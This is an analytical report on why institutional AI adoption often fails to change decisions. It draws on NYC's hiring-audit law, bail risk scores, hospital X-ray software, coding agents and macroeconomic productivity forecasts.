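DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence, the data they used and how companies posted the results. These are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so 17 of the 32 companies did not necessarily break the law. DCWP did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office for its reviews.

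The comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the staff's calls about hiring software never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that advises employers on these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

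DCWP received only two complaints in two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). Misdirected calls probably explain little of this, because even if everyone complained by phone and callers were misdirected as often as the testers were, two recorded complaints would imply only about eight attempts. A more likely reason is that applicants seldom know that software has scored them, and those who do know cannot tell how much weight the employer gave the score.

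DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because of limited resources. But all 32 companies in its review had already published an audit. Such a review can find faults in published documents but can't identify employers that use a covered tool and publish nothing. The lack of evidence is therefore a poor guide to how many such employers there are.

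The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help from the city's technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. The declined measures were the most likely to reach employers that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

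### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became head of DCWP in January 2026 and quickly brought larger cases. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms, a suit to shut down another delivery company, and a judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. It lists cases up to April, none of them under Local Law 144.

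The department has since moved closer to scrutinizing hiring software. In an autumn speech, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws against harms from AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's key areas of scrutiny and advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, which should make it easier to investigate without waiting for a complaint.

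A city council bill from May would go further by creating an office for AI oversight inside DCWP, Hoodline reports. The office would take complaints through an online portal and recommend enforcement. The portal would keep complaints from getting lost, but it would not notify applicants that an employer had scored them.

### Strong for investors, weak for the city

An employer can gain by telling investors that AI drives its recruitment while telling New York City that its recruiters decide. Companies such as Presto and Nate raised money by overstating what their AI could do. In New York, an employer that admits its software counts more than any other factor in hiring must pay for an audit, publish the results and warn applicants. An employer may be able to defend both statements, because "drives" has no legal definition and the employer itself decides how much weight the software gets.

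The Plainfield police paid for predictions and ignored them. An employer has the opposite gap between policy and practice if its policy leaves the decision to recruiters but they follow the score every time. Its official account then understates the software's role. Researchers could look for such cases by comparing what companies write about AI recruitment in their annual reports with what they post on their careers pages, but they would still need hiring records to establish which account was accurate.

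Some employers may respond to the law by giving the score less weight in practice. This would change their hiring decisions, which the law's designers might welcome, but outsiders could not tell it from a change made only in the paperwork.

Employers that accept that the law applies to them still have a reason to keep a bad audit result private. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for withholding an audit and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more, but the settlement they cite, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, was only $365,000. The likelihood of a fine matters more than its size. If an employer thinks it has a 1 in 100 chance of being fined, its expected cost is at most about $5,500 a year, whereas publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help any rejected applicant who wants to sue.

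There is some evidence that employers withhold audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors have a commercial interest in saying that tools need audits, but admitting that clients break the law does little to help their business. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in the city.

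Wright and colleagues would base the law's scope on what a tool is for. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer claims to use it. Employers A and B would then have the same duties. But the law would also cover scores that recruiters never open, and a list of audited tools would become another count of deployed tools. That may be acceptable for a law against discrimination, since an unnecessary audit does less harm than an undetected bias.

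### What the law has created

The best case for the law comes from its critics' research. Before 2023 no employer had to measure how its hiring software treated different groups, and when employers did, few outsiders could see the results. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports covering 116 audits published by early November 2024 and released the results as an open dataset, so other researchers can compare tools, auditors and years. The law also created a market for independent auditors, who now have experience that other governments can draw on.

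That record is far from complete. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although many of those programs may fall outside the law. DCWP keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the documents.

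Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work inside companies, by making them measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. Some employers have stopped using such tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). If these tools had been choosing applicants, this is a rare case of a disclosure rule changing how institutions decide, even without enforcement.

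It is less clear whether applicants benefit. One commenter on the city's rules argued that recruiters glance at a CV for ten seconds, reject it on instinct and leave no record of why. The law doesn't require audits of recruiters, so an employer that drops a tool with a published impact ratio of 0.85 may replace it with people whose ratio nobody has measured. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest requiring employers to report on the alternative to the software too.

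A public register would be a simpler improvement, and both groups of researchers recommend one. It would preserve old audits and let DCWP see whose yearly audit was overdue, though it would not reveal employers that wrongly claim the law doesn't cover them. DCWP found the 32 companies it reviewed in publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, for which some of the same researchers had gathered the audits by hand.

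## Why the gap opens and when it closes

The gap between adoption and decisions has five possible explanations. Institutions may adopt AI to look legitimate, decision-makers may be free to ignore it, the work around the tool may have stayed the same, the tool may not be good enough to follow, or researchers may have looked too early to see decisions change. These explanations compete less than they seem to, because the seven cases broke down at different steps.

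| Case | Where the steps from claim to effect broke |
|---|---|
| Company filings | At the announcement in the false claims; elsewhere the filings don't show later steps |
| Surveys and usage records | Between consultation and the firm's results |
| Bail scores | In Kentucky, reliance faded; in Dane County, decisions changed but outcomes did not |
| Pennsylvania's sentencing tool | At consultation |
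| Hospital AI | Between purchase and access for about two and a half years, then between faster reports and earlier diagnosis |
| Government lists | Unknown after access |
| New York City's hiring law | Unknown after purchase |

Filings, government lists and the hiring law mostly record what institutions say about themselves. They can help explain why institutions make or avoid claims, but only the other four cases include evidence of what staff did.

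### Adopting AI to look legitimate

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations keep up the structures that outsiders expect of them. If this drives AI adoption, institutions should adopt a tool when others press them to, care little whether anyone uses it, and keep it officially in place after it fails. Pennsylvania fits all three predictions. The legislature ordered the tool, the Commission launched it without testing whether judges would use it, and the Commission's director was still presenting it to senators two years after the Commission's own analysis found no change in judges' behaviour.

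Empty claims about AI are also easy to make. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, argues that outsiders often lack the technical knowledge to check what a company says about AI, so they judge the company by its visible claims. Staff feel pressure to adopt AI too. In *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), several designers of digital products said they used AI more because their organisation expected them to adopt or showcase it than because they needed it.

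Dane County fits this explanation less well. A court that wanted only to look modern would be unlikely to let researchers withhold the score in half of its cases, although the county did extend the score to every eligible defendant in custody before the final results came out. New York's employers fit even less well, because the law gives them a reason to understate what their software does. The idea that institutions tell each audience what it wants to hear could explain both boasting and concealment, but it predicts little unless the researcher names the audience in advance.

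*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that growing regulatory pressure leads organisations to set up more ethics committees, audits and reporting systems without a matching gain in control over their AI. Researchers could begin to test this by comparing similar firms under strict and loose rules.

Legitimacy explains well why institutions buy and announce AI tools, but not why one judge looks at the score and a colleague in the same courthouse never does.

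### Free to ignore the tool

Most of the judges and doctors in these cases could leave a tool's output unread without consequences for themselves, but following it could get them into trouble. If these incentives matter, use should rise when an institution penalizes people for ignoring the tool or protects them when they follow it.

The most direct evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people who either make decisions in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector or study those who do. Four factors shaped whether people consulted AI: their own background, their perception of the tool, the consequences for themselves, and the implications for others, such as patients or employers.

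People's experience and the consequences they face both affect how they use their discretion. Experienced people tended to trust their own judgement, and one interviewee said that decision-makers treat an AI recommendation as "just another piece of information". A medical researcher said that doctors who are liable for a patient, and pay for expensive insurance because of it, will not welcome an algorithm's instructions unless someone else takes on that liability. An interviewee from the legal field said judges feared that a wrong decision made with AI could hurt them in a later election. Extra work also mattered, especially in jobs where people were already close to burnout.

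Kentucky fits this explanation best. Once the state recommended release, judges granted it more often, even to people who were obviously low risk. This suggests that the recommendation made release safer for the judge.

Liability cannot be decisive on its own. Interviewees said that a lawyer could face serious legal consequences if an AI search missed an important document, yet lawyers use such searches, while doctors seldom use similar tools to go through patients' histories. The hours a lawyer saves may outweigh the legal risk. Discretion also explains little about the Pennsylvania judges who did not know where to find the notation, or about Dane County's judges, who were free to ignore the printouts but whose decisions still moved towards them.

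Between October 2023 and October 2024, Yu and colleagues interviewed people in the United States who all had experience with AI. The interviews are therefore more useful for understanding why people hesitate over a tool they know than why others never try one.

### The work around the tool stayed the same

AI may speed up one step while the next takes as long as before. Work should then queue after the faster step, and the final result should hardly change. LungIMPACT, the chest X-ray trial, found almost exactly this, with reports arriving 13 hours sooner but patients getting a diagnosis no faster.

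Companies describe something similar. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that individuals report gains while their companies see hardly any results. Peck also describes a dinner of human resources executives where one participant had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what value it had created. INSEAD Knowledge's *What AI Adoption in Global Firms Really Looks Like* draws on a workshop of about 30 people, most of whose firms could get powerful systems but struggled to fit them into existing structures. These are anecdotes, several from people who earn a living by helping companies reorganise, so the hospital trial is much stronger evidence.

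Some firms leave their work unchanged on purpose. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that companies are halting projects that could leave them liable. Banks, for instance, worry about having to pay when an AI agent buys something the customer didn't want.

Dane County does not fit this pattern. No queue formed after the judge's decision, and the outcome stayed the same because the choice between a signature bond and cash bail rarely affected what defendants did.

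### A tool not worth following

People may ignore a tool because its advice is poor. If so, they should use better tools more, and their use of a bad tool should fall as they gain experience with it. Virginia's judges used their risk scores less over time, and even a better score would have explained little of the variation in reoffending.

One person interviewed by Yu and colleagues described AI-written social media posts as intern-level work, good enough to play with but not to publish. Another objected that a defence lawyer can cross-examine a probation officer about a prediction but cannot question a score. Opinions also changed with experience. A public health worker had once asked a model for a vaccine analogy suited to Black communities and got one about bulletproof vests, but in a later test the model no longer did this.

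The quality of a tool does not fully explain whether people use it. In one experiment, chest X-ray software working alone scored higher than radiologists who could see its findings, so the radiologists were ignoring advice that would have helped them. Pennsylvania's judges had not learned from experience that their tool was poor, so although they may have been right to ignore it, that would have been luck.

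### Measured too soon

A gap caused by early measurement should shrink in later measurements. It shrank in the English hospital programme, where the number of trusts using the software rose from 24 to 64 in under two years. Participants in the INSEAD workshop described 12 to 18 months with few visible gains, and McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that AI lowered American manufacturers' productivity before raising it.

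The gap can also widen over time. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions substantially at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. In company filings, the share of AI passages that describe AI in use fell in 2023 and had not recovered by 2025. Early measurements are worth repeating, but they do not show whether the gap will narrow or widen.

Unchanged work and weak tools have the strongest support of the five explanations, because randomised trials in hospitals and in Dane County provide direct evidence about them. The evidence for discretion comes from interviews and Kentucky's records. Legitimacy is the hardest to test because it concerns motives.

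### Software development, where practice did change

Programmers have changed how they work, and their work leaves detailed records. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures from GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code. AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging) in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells such an agent. An independent estimate, *Agentic Much?* (2026), found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29% of GitHub projects in February. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because one counts pull requests and the other counts projects, but both measure use rather than purchases.

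Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company rolled out two agents, Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI, in January 2026. Early users merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents (margin of error 14.5% to 33.7%), based on a comparison with engineers who used neither. The gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months, whereas an earlier study of the AI code editor Cursor found a gain that disappeared by the third month.

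The early users chose to start, so they may have differed from the others in ways the estimate missed. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect. They also found that the same engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks without one, though those weeks may also have had easier tasks. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which announced shortly after the study period that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and move them to its own tool.

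After code is merged, more work remains before the software is delivered. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

| Measure | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI coding tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
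| Releases of finished software | 30% |

In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for too little of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, finished output *Y* depends on code *X* and human effort *H*:

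*Y* = ∛[2 ÷ (1/*X*³ + 1/*H*³)]

If code and human work both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck inside companies. In data from 718 firms, adopting agents raised pull requests by 23% but did not significantly raise the number of finished tasks, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more code back for changes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites records from 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

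In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Afterward, they wrote 77% longer pull request descriptions and tested more. Their reviews also became quicker and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found longer reviews, perhaps because the two studies covered different kinds of projects.

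Some companies also now build software with AI instead of buying it, as Tinkoff and colleagues found. According to webindia123's *AI coding agents threaten to reshape software spending* (2026), which covers the same McKinsey survey, nearly half of the companies that McKinsey classes as AI high performers had skipped at least one purchase for this reason, even if only of a single feature, compared with 31% of the rest. Yet only 10% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in software engineering, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. A company can evidently change a purchase decision without using agents on a large scale.

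Developers use AI tools and work differently because of them, so software development has largely closed the gap between policy and practice. Part of the gap between means and ends remains, because the amount of finished software has grown much less than the amount of code.

### What code has that bail and X-rays lack

Developers can check much of an AI's output quickly, because they can see whether a program runs and automatic tests catch many other mistakes. A public health worker made the same point to Yu and colleagues about spreadsheets, since a wrong formula usually fails as soon as someone types it in. By contrast, a bail judge never learns how a detained person would have behaved at home, and a radiologist may wait weeks to find out whether a shadow was cancer. The review bottleneck shows that quick checks are only partial, because code can pass every test and still be badly designed.

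Mistakes in code are also easier to undo than mistakes in court, where a judge can't give back a month someone has spent in jail. Developers save their work in steps, so they can usually return to an earlier version, although they can't recall data that a faulty program has leaked.

A coding agent also does part of the job, so its user saves time immediately. A risk score is only advice, and the judge still has to hear the case. In Pennsylvania, the risk-score tool would have added work by prompting reports that judges had managed without.

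These differences are plausible reasons for faster uptake, but nobody has tested them separately. Software companies also have more technical staff and fewer legal constraints than courts. Comparing tasks within one profession would be a fairer test. Yu and colleagues' interviewees were more optimistic about AI for low-stakes administrative work in medicine than for decisions about patients, which is consistent with these explanations.

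### What has narrowed the gap elsewhere

Albright's study is good evidence that Kentucky's law changed decisions at first, though the effect faded. But the law combined a default, a requirement to state a reason for departing from it and an official recommendation, so her study can't show how much each contributed. None of the seven cases isolates the effect of written reasons. Requiring them might make judges think harder, or just make agreeing with the tool the easier option.

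**Redesigned work.** Among the hospital studies, waits fell most in a small study of a redesigned service that used no AI. In software, McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* describes how three teams at Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, used AI agents at every stage from customer research to bug fixes and completed 2.2 times as many pull requests. McKinsey chose the example, sells this kind of advice and reports no comparison group, so the case shows little more than that such gains are possible.

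At Microsoft, the best predictor of who would try Copilot CLI was use by other engineers under the same second-level manager. Where more than a quarter of them had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than where none had. That would raise a 5% chance of starting in a given week to about 14%. Use by the engineer's own manager raised the odds by 82%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cannot tell whether engineers copied one another or whether similar people worked together. Engineers who already used an older version of Copilot were more likely to try the new one but less likely to stay with it, perhaps because they had something familiar to go back to.

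An institution can also remove the person from the decision, as the Small Business Administration did when it designed a tool to clear low-risk loans automatically. That closes the gap between policy and practice completely, but then nobody can override a bad recommendation.

### When an unchanged decision is right

An unchanged decision is the right result when the tool would not have improved it, or when the improvement would have cost more than it was worth. On average, consulting a tool pays if

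*r* × *g* > *k*,

where *r* is the share of consultations that change a decision, as before, *g* is the average benefit of a change, and *k* is the cost of a consultation, including the time it takes to check the output. Suppose a credit score changes a loan officer's mind in 20% of cases and each change earns the bank £50. Consulting the score is then worth £10 on average, so an officer who spends £5 worth of time on it should do so. If each change earned only £20, a consultation would be worth £4, and officers would be right to leave the score closed.

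In Dane County, *g* was close to zero for crime and missed hearings because cash bail deterred hardly anyone. In Pennsylvania, *k* could include weeks in jail for a low-risk defendant waiting for a report that was unlikely to affect the sentence. Getting judges in either place to use the tool more would have improved little besides the adoption figures.

Even a useful tool should often leave a decision unchanged, because the officer may already have been right or the tool may be wrong about the case. Most of the X-ray software's disagreements with the radiology reports, for example, needed no action. A decision may also depend on something the tool does not predict, as when Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants because of their age.

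Staff who disagree with a tool can also be wrong, as readers in LungIMPACT clearly were in a few cancer cases. An institution can find out how often this happens by having experts review a random sample of overrides, as that trial did with disagreements. If staff are right nearly every time, it makes sense to drop the tool, as Plainfield's police eventually did, and to take it off the list of AI in use.

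## What the gap means for economic forecasts

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth need to know how much work people do with it. Adoption rates are easier to find, but a forecaster who relies on one will assign Plainfield's ignored predictions the same gain as a tool that staff use all day. A simple forecast multiplies three numbers:

gain = share of firms using AI × share of working time in which they use it × saving on that time

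In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI. Suppose a forecaster ignores how much working time is spent using AI and assumes that it makes each of those firms 10% more productive. The forecast gain is then 0.69 × 0.10 = 6.9%, or more than three years of American productivity growth at its current rate.

The executives in the same survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is 3.75% of a 40-hour week. If AI saves a quarter of that time, which is also an assumption, the gain is 0.0375 × 0.25, or about 0.9%. This estimate doesn't need to be multiplied by the share of firms using AI, because an average over all executives already includes those whose firms have no AI. The survey's wording doesn't make clear whether executives who never use AI count as zero in the average. If the 1.5 hours covers only users, who were a little over two-thirds of the executives,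 the gain falls to about 0.6%.

Neither result is a usable forecast, because the 1.5-hour figure leaves out the executives' staff. If the whole workforce used AI for six hours a week, the same 25% saving would give a 3.75% gain. The formula is more useful for working out how much AI use a given gain would require. At a 25% saving, a 6.9% gain would require workers to average about 11 hours of AI use a week, counting those at firms without AI. Danish chatbot users, in occupations where chatbots ought to help, reported saving only about 3% of their time.

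The executives' own predictions would require a much smaller increase in AI use. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, which would take about two more hours of use a week at a 25% time saving. American executives expected 2.25%, which would take between three and four more hours. Both predictions are believable if firms turn the saved time into sales.

### Acemoglu's discount for adoption

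In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu made an early forecast that discounts for adoption, working with tasks instead of firms. He calculates the gain in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) by multiplying the share of GDP from tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. He started with the roughly 20% of tasks that AI could do or substantially help with, and assumed that automating 23% of them would be profitable within the decade, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. He then multiplied that share by the labour saving of about 27% suggested by experiments with chatbots, and by labour's share of the tasks' cost, which is a little over half.

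The 23% comes from a study of where computer vision would be cheaper than paying people. It accounts for cost but not for staff ignoring a working tool, as Pennsylvania's judges did, so actual use could be lower than Acemoglu allowed. On the other hand, the share of tasks worth automating should rise as AI gets cheaper. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient every year.

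Other economists have kept the formula and changed the inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses newer estimates and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects a productivity gain of about 1.5% by 2035. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 AI models or no AI. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. Extrapolating from this, Merali estimated that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% in a decade.

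| Estimate | Exposed tasks | Share worth automating | Gain on those tasks | Labour's share | Result over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Merali | 19.9% | No discount | 175.1% | 57% | 20% |
| Merali's inputs with Acemoglu's discount | 19.9% | 23% | 175.1% | 57% | 4.6% |
| The same, with the gain converted to a cost saving | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 57% | 1.7% |

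The last two rows are recalculations. The third restores Acemoglu's 23%, which Merali leaves out, and the fourth also corrects for a difference in units. A cost saving cannot exceed 100%, so 175.1% must be a rise in output per hour, and someone who produces 2.75 times as much in an hour needs 64% less time for each task. For changes this large, the true gain also depends on how much more people buy of whatever has become cheaper, so 1.7% is a cautious figure. Most of the gap between 0.7% and 20% nevertheless comes from these two choices, which have little to do with how good the models are.

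Merali's participants practised with their model and then did a task typical of their profession. AI raised their earnings per minute, which depended on both speed and quality, by $1.58 on analytical tasks. On tasks that needed several steps with other software, the rise was only $0.34 and could have been due to chance. Participants had a text chatbot with limited access to other tools, so the experiment may understate what AI agents can do. It also did not measure how often people would use AI in their own jobs. Better models produced better work on their own, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed about the same. Merali infers that users settle for work that is good enough. If so, firms that keep a person in charge of every task will get less from each new model than firms that let the model finish the job.

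*Contra Acemoglu on AI* accuses Acemoglu of claiming to cover all of AI's effects on the economy while leaving out the most important ones. He did set aside the possibility that AI would transform science, because he thought this unlikely to matter within ten years. This omission is a good reason not to read his 0.7% figure as a forecast of AI's total effect on the economy. It matters less if the figure is read as an estimate of what existing firms would gain on their existing tasks, at least with the AI of 2024.

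### Dynamos and the J-curve

Electric power is a well-known precedent for slow gains from a major technology. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) retells the economic historian Paul David's account of it. Factories were organized around a large central engine that drove every machine through belts. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts gained little. The main advantage of electricity was that each machine could have its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, but they had to redesign the factory to do so. The large gains came only after 1914–17, decades after the first power stations.

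In 2021, economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related pattern, the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, it also has to retrain staff and reorganise work. Official statistics count the cost of this effort but miss most of the value it creates.

Suppose a firm with 100 staff sells £10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign how it works, and sales fall to £9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm has built something valuable. Two years later all 100 staff are back at their usual jobs and sales reach £12 million. Productivity appears to have jumped by a third, but it is only 20% above where it started. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later. McElheran and colleagues found a similar dip and recovery among American manufacturers that adopted AI.

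The J-curve predicts weak productivity figures while firms reorganise, followed by a surge. David's history predicts that the surge will wait until firms have rebuilt their operations, perhaps until old equipment wears out or new competitors appear. Either way, the gain depends on the redesign. Many of the companies that executives described to Peck have bought AI tools but not worked out what to do next. Such a company isn't building anything that would raise its productivity later, so its flat productivity isn't the bottom of a J-curve. National statistics don't separate these companies from those halfway through a reorganisation, so an economist who attributes weak growth to the J-curve also needs evidence of what firms are spending on redesign.

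### American figures in late 2026

Brynjolfsson thinks the productivity surge has started. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the "harvest phase" had begun. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, disagree about the cause. They find that productivity growth rose mostly before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on the national figure still appears small, though they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

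Newer data give Brynjolfsson's reading little support. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI's gains had begun to arrive, growth should have risen. But the figure doesn't rule out a small effect from AI. A gain of 0.9%, spread over the four years since ChatGPT came out, adds less than a quarter of a point to annual growth, which ordinary swings in the data would hide.

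AI's effect on spending is much easier to see. American spending on data centres and their equipment is running at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Furman used a Federal Reserve model to estimate how large the economy would have been without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%.

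The investment firm Apollo gives a larger estimate in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, attributing 1.3 of roughly 2 percentage points of growth over three quarters to AI investment. That figure includes software and appears to count the investment without subtracting imports, so it is a better guide to where the money was spent than to how much the economy grew.

Neither estimate measures how much AI is used. Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone uses them. Furman left productivity gains out of his simulation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". Peck reports that Apollo's own chief economist, Torsten Slok, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had stayed flat at the large listed companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. AI investment can therefore produce strong growth in the same quarter that AI's customers show little benefit.

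Investors are betting that this will change. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That is a larger share of the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. To produce annual gains of that size at a 25% saving, the average American worker would have to use AI for nearly six hours a week, about four times what the executives reported. This estimate is rough because American data centres also serve consumers and foreign customers. Some of their capacity goes into developing better AI, which the forecasters who expect the fastest change consider the most important use.

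### The dispute over speed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. The change will take that long, they argue, because new methods must first become useful products, people must then learn to use them, and organisations and laws must finally adapt, and there is a limit to how fast each stage can happen.

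Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a follow-up that September, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". They wrote that counting the people with access to AI is not enough without knowing how long they use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while the slow steps depend on regulation or on other people. LungIMPACT found this pattern in chest X-rays.

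Their position has changed since then. In 2025 they wrote that AI was nowhere close to automating AI research, and that doing so would not remove the barriers outside the laboratory. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards such automation. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace.

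The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the opposing case on the same day. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI company in 2027 would be better off with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

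Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator with unusual access to the company, estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not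 work on this study.

The forecast has weaknesses that its authors partly admit. They published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. One of their methods extrapolates from staff estimates of their own productivity, which may be too optimistic. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they revised the figure to about 75% in July. Even that pace is very fast, given that many readers thought the scenario far-fetched. Lifland and colleagues now put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario.

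### Going round slow institutions

AI could change the economy quickly even if existing firms change slowly. First, new companies could organise their work around AI from the start. If 1% of workers moved to firms that were twice as productive, national productivity would rise by about 1%, slightly more than the 0.9% gain from every worker using AI as little as the executives do. Second, agents could work without supervision. The forecast formula assumes that the gain depends on how long staff spend with the tool, which is no longer true once an agent can finish a job while nobody is at work. Third, AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better agents sooner and bring both of the other changes forward.

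New competitors can more plausibly bypass slow institutions in some sectors than in others. A start-up can take a slow bank's borrowers or a software company's customers. But nobody can set up a rival court to take over Dane County's bail hearings, and a hospital with excellent software still needs CT scanners. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug development, where AI may find candidate drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They suggest looking for ways to speed up trials rather than treating the bottleneck as permanent.

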